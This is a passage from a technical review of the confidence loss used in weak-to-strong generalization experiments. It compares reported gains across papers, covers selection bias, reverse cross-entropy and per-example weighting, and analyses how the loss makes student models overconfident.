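The Bregman paper tests the confidence loss on the AlexNet and DINO image experiment, which the 2023 study did not do. Pretraining leakage can't explain a gain in this experiment. The smaller student, ResNet-50, reached 61.7% accuracy with or without the loss. For the stronger student, ViT-B/8, the loss raised accuracy from 66.7% to 68.1%, which is about 7.5 points of PGR if the supervisor and the ceiling were as accurate as in 2023. Stronger students also gained more on the language tasks.

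On Amazon product reviews, the same paper found gains of 0.3 to 0.6 points with Qwen models. Accuracy under naive finetuning was already 95.5% or higher, and the test set had only 1,000 reviews, so the gains amount to three to six more reviews classified correctly.

### The advantage of picking the best setting

The Bregman paper, published in 2026, is the most recent of these direct comparisons. Across preference data, product reviews and images, the confidence loss beat naive finetuning in 11 of 17 cases. But the researchers trained the confidence loss with two maximum weights and three warm-up lengths and reported the best of the six results, while naive finetuning, which uses plain cross-entropy, had no such settings to choose from.

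Choosing the best of six settings can create an apparent gain by chance. Suppose the confidence loss has no effect, and random variation between settings has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of six independent results will, on average, be about 0.63 points above the mean. Most of the reported gains are smaller than that. The six settings share data and models, so the boost from choosing the best one is probably smaller, but it is still a reason to discount small differences.

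On preference data about harmlessness, the confidence loss did worse in five of six cases, even with the choice of settings in its favour. On preference data about helpfulness, it did better in all six, by 0.6 points on average. The largest gains were for the largest student, Qwen-14B, which improved from 66.0% to 67.7% with a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor and from 67.9% to 69.2% with a 7-billion-parameter one. Those two gains are too large to dismiss easily as a result of picking the best setting, and they suggest that the loss can help somewhat on preference data when the student is large enough.

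A combination of ordinary and reverse cross-entropy outperformed the confidence loss and every other method in all 17 cases. However, the researchers picked the best of several settings for each combination.

### Why reverse cross-entropy competes with it

For a student probability p and a weak label w, reverse cross-entropy is

RCE = −[p log w + (1 − p) log(1 − w)]

Its derivative with respect to p is log((1 − w)/w), which doesn't depend on p. Multiplying by p(1 − p), the slope of the sigmoid, gives the gradient with respect to the student's logit:

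p(1 − p) · log((1 − w)/w)

With a weak label of 0.7, the reverse cross-entropy gradient for an undecided student at 0.5 is −0.21, almost the same as the −0.20 from ordinary cross-entropy. For a student at 0.1, it is only −0.08, compared with −0.60. Reverse cross-entropy therefore pushes a student that confidently disagrees toward the weak label much less, which was one aim of the confidence loss, and it needs no threshold or warm-up.

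However, reverse cross-entropy never pushes the student away from the supervisor's answer. With enough training, a student at 0.1 would still cross 0.5 and continue towards 1, since nothing stops it at 0.7. The student therefore also ends up overconfident, but in the supervisor's answer.

*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* keeps the student's hardened prediction as 20% of the loss but replaces the ordinary cross-entropy on the weak label with reverse cross-entropy. In tests on harmlessness data with GPT-2 models, this consistently beat the version with ordinary cross-entropy. Without the confidence term, reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of 12 GPT-2 comparisons. With Pythia models, reverse losses beat ordinary ones in only 7 of 12. The paper suggests that Pythia supervisors produce less noisy labels, which would leave less for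 a robust loss to correct.

### A separate weight for each example

*Vision Superalignment* calculates the mixing weight for each example from the discrepancy between a soft prediction and its hardened version. Measured by cross-entropy, that discrepancy is 0.67 for a prediction of 0.51 and 0.01 for one of 0.99, so the loss can treat uncertain and confident predictions differently. But in the comparison on language tasks above, these per-example weights beat naive finetuning in only two of six cases, and they beat the single weight in only two.

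Cao and colleagues also used a weight that varies during training. Their student, a 7-billion-parameter model that can process video, learned to judge which of two videos looked better. The supervision came from five existing quality models and from artificially degraded videos. After the warm-up, the confidence term's share of the loss was

λ = exp(L_conf/T) / (exp(L_conf/T) + exp(L_CE/T))

where L_conf is the entropy of the student's predictions, L_CE is the cross-entropy against the labels, and T is 0.1. The formula gives more weight to whichever loss is larger. Here are its effects in a simplified case with two classes:

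| Student's prediction | L_conf | L_CE | Share of the confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confident, agrees with the label | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Undecided | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 95% confident, disagrees with the label | 0.20 | 3.00 | almost 0 |

A student that confidently disagrees therefore trains almost entirely on the label. Cao and colleagues say the loss is meant to do the opposite, reinforcing confident predictions that diverge from weak labels. They report clear gains on kinds of video the supervisors hadn't trained on, but on familiar kinds the correlation between the student's ranking and human ratings hardly changed, going from 0.858 to 0.857. Whatever caused the gains, they aren't evidence for letting the student override its labels.

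*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* had more success with a classifier that predicts whether the strong model knows the answer to a question. If the estimated probability is above 0.8, the strong model's own answer replaces the weak label. Otherwise, the weak label is kept but smoothed somewhat towards the labels of similar examples. This method gave the highest PGR in all six cases, including 15% on the yes/no questions where the confidence loss had done harm.

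The method has an advantage over the confidence loss because its classifier learned from true labels on a separate set of science questions. The classifier transferred well to other science questions, but it did no better than guessing on school mathematics problems. Still, as in Wen and colleagues' work on chat preferences, deciding example by example when to trust the student worked better than trusting it equally everywhere.

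### Text generation

Cui and colleagues tested one task in which the student writes text. In slot filling, the model reads a request to a home assistant, such as a reminder about a meeting, and writes out the details it contains, such as the time. The score, a version of F1, gives partial credit for answers that are nearly right. The confidence loss lowered it with four of the five supervisors:

| Supervisor | Naive finetuning | Confidence loss |
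|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 0.687 | 0.673 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.660 | 0.696 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.702 | 0.691 |
| BLOOM-1B1 | 0.690 | 0.684 |
| TinyLlama | 0.667 | 0.658 |

The exception isn't very informative, because the naive result with OPT-1.3B varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.059). Most of the declines are within the variation between runs, so the evidence of harm is weak too. But the results don't show the consistent gain that the same team found on science questions.

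One likely reason is that if the supervisor has started to write the wrong time, the student's most likely next token may continue the mistake, and hardening then reinforces it. Chess moves would raise the same problem. Cui and colleagues' Bayesian combination of five supervisors scored 0.721 with the confidence term and 0.718 without it, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs.

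### Does the loss make students overconfident?

Accuracy and ranking scores can't show overconfidence, but the formula for the target predicts it. Keep the simplifying assumptions of a fixed cut-off at 0.5 and a separate probability for each example, and use the 2023 maximum weight of 0.75. If the weak label gives the student's chosen class a probability u, the student's confidence in that class settles at

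c = 0.25u + 0.75

So every prediction ends up at least 75% confident, however little the student knows about the question.

Whether this is a problem depends on how accurate the student becomes. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time and gives every label a confidence of 0.6, it is perfectly calibrated. The student's confidence settles at 0.90 where it agrees with the supervisor and at 0.85 where it disagrees, since the label then gives the student's class 0.4. Its average confidence is therefore between 85% and 90%, whatever it has learned. If the loss works well and the student reaches 84% accuracy, it is only slightly overconfident. If the student stays at 70%, it is overconfident by 15 to 20 points. A naively finetuned student with the same 70% accuracy would be underconfident, with a confidence near 60%.

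In this example, the student is also more confident in answers it shares with the supervisor, including shared mistakes (0.90), than in its corrections of the supervisor (0.85). Someone who accepted only the student's most confident answers would keep the shared mistakes and discard the corrections. Rescaling all the probabilities afterwards would lower the confidence but leave their order unchanged.

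### Evidence from repeated self-training

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, measured how a language model's confidence changes when it repeatedly trains on its own answers. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, finetuned it on those answers, and repeated this for five rounds. After each round they tested it on 600 multiple-choice questions.

Accuracy barely changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7%, and the model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before. But its overall level of confidence, which the researchers call its temperature, rose. The original model was already badly overconfident, so they first rescaled its probabilities to match its accuracy. When they applied the same rescaling after the last round, average confidence was 4.9 points above accuracy. Accuracy among the most confident fifth of answers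 also fell, from 86.7% to 80.0%.

Their explanation applies directly to hardened targets. If a model trains on labels sampled from its own predictions, the average gradient is zero. Suppose a student gives class 1 a probability of 0.8. Four times in five, the sampled label is 1 and pushes that probability up with a strength of 0.2. The rest of the time, the label is 0 and pushes it down with a strength of 0.8. These pushes cancel on average, for the same reason that a soft target held fixed has no effect. Hardening always picks class 1, so only the upward push remains.

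Part of the sharpening in the experiment came from the sampling procedure, which dropped unlikely tokens and so made the training answers less varied than the model's real distribution. Most of the rest came from fitting each answer twice. When Sumit and colleagues removed both causes, the model's uncertainty about its answers stayed flat over the rounds, though they ran that version only once. A hardened prediction drops every alternative, not just the unlikely ones, so it should sharpen a model more than their sampling did.

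The weak labels limit how much the student can sharpen. The self-trained model had no outside labels, whereas at least a quarter of the student's target always comes from the supervisor, which keeps the student's confidence below 1 unless the weak label is also certain. Outside labels can strongly counteract sharpening. When Sumit and colleagues replaced half of the model's answers with reference answers, its average confidence after five rounds was 19 points below its accuracy. Their experiment supports the prediction that the confidence loss sharpens students, but it gives little indication of how much, because it also used short written answers and several rounds of training.

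Their remedy was to adjust the temperature after each round until the model's average uncertainty matched that of the calibrated original. This worked almost as well as recalibrating with true labels, but it would be hard to use for a strong student, which has no calibrated original for its task because it starts with a new output layer. The supervisor is the only other reference, and matching its uncertainty would make the student too cautious if the student had really improved. Without some true labels, developers would have no direct way to tell how much to reduce the student's confidence.
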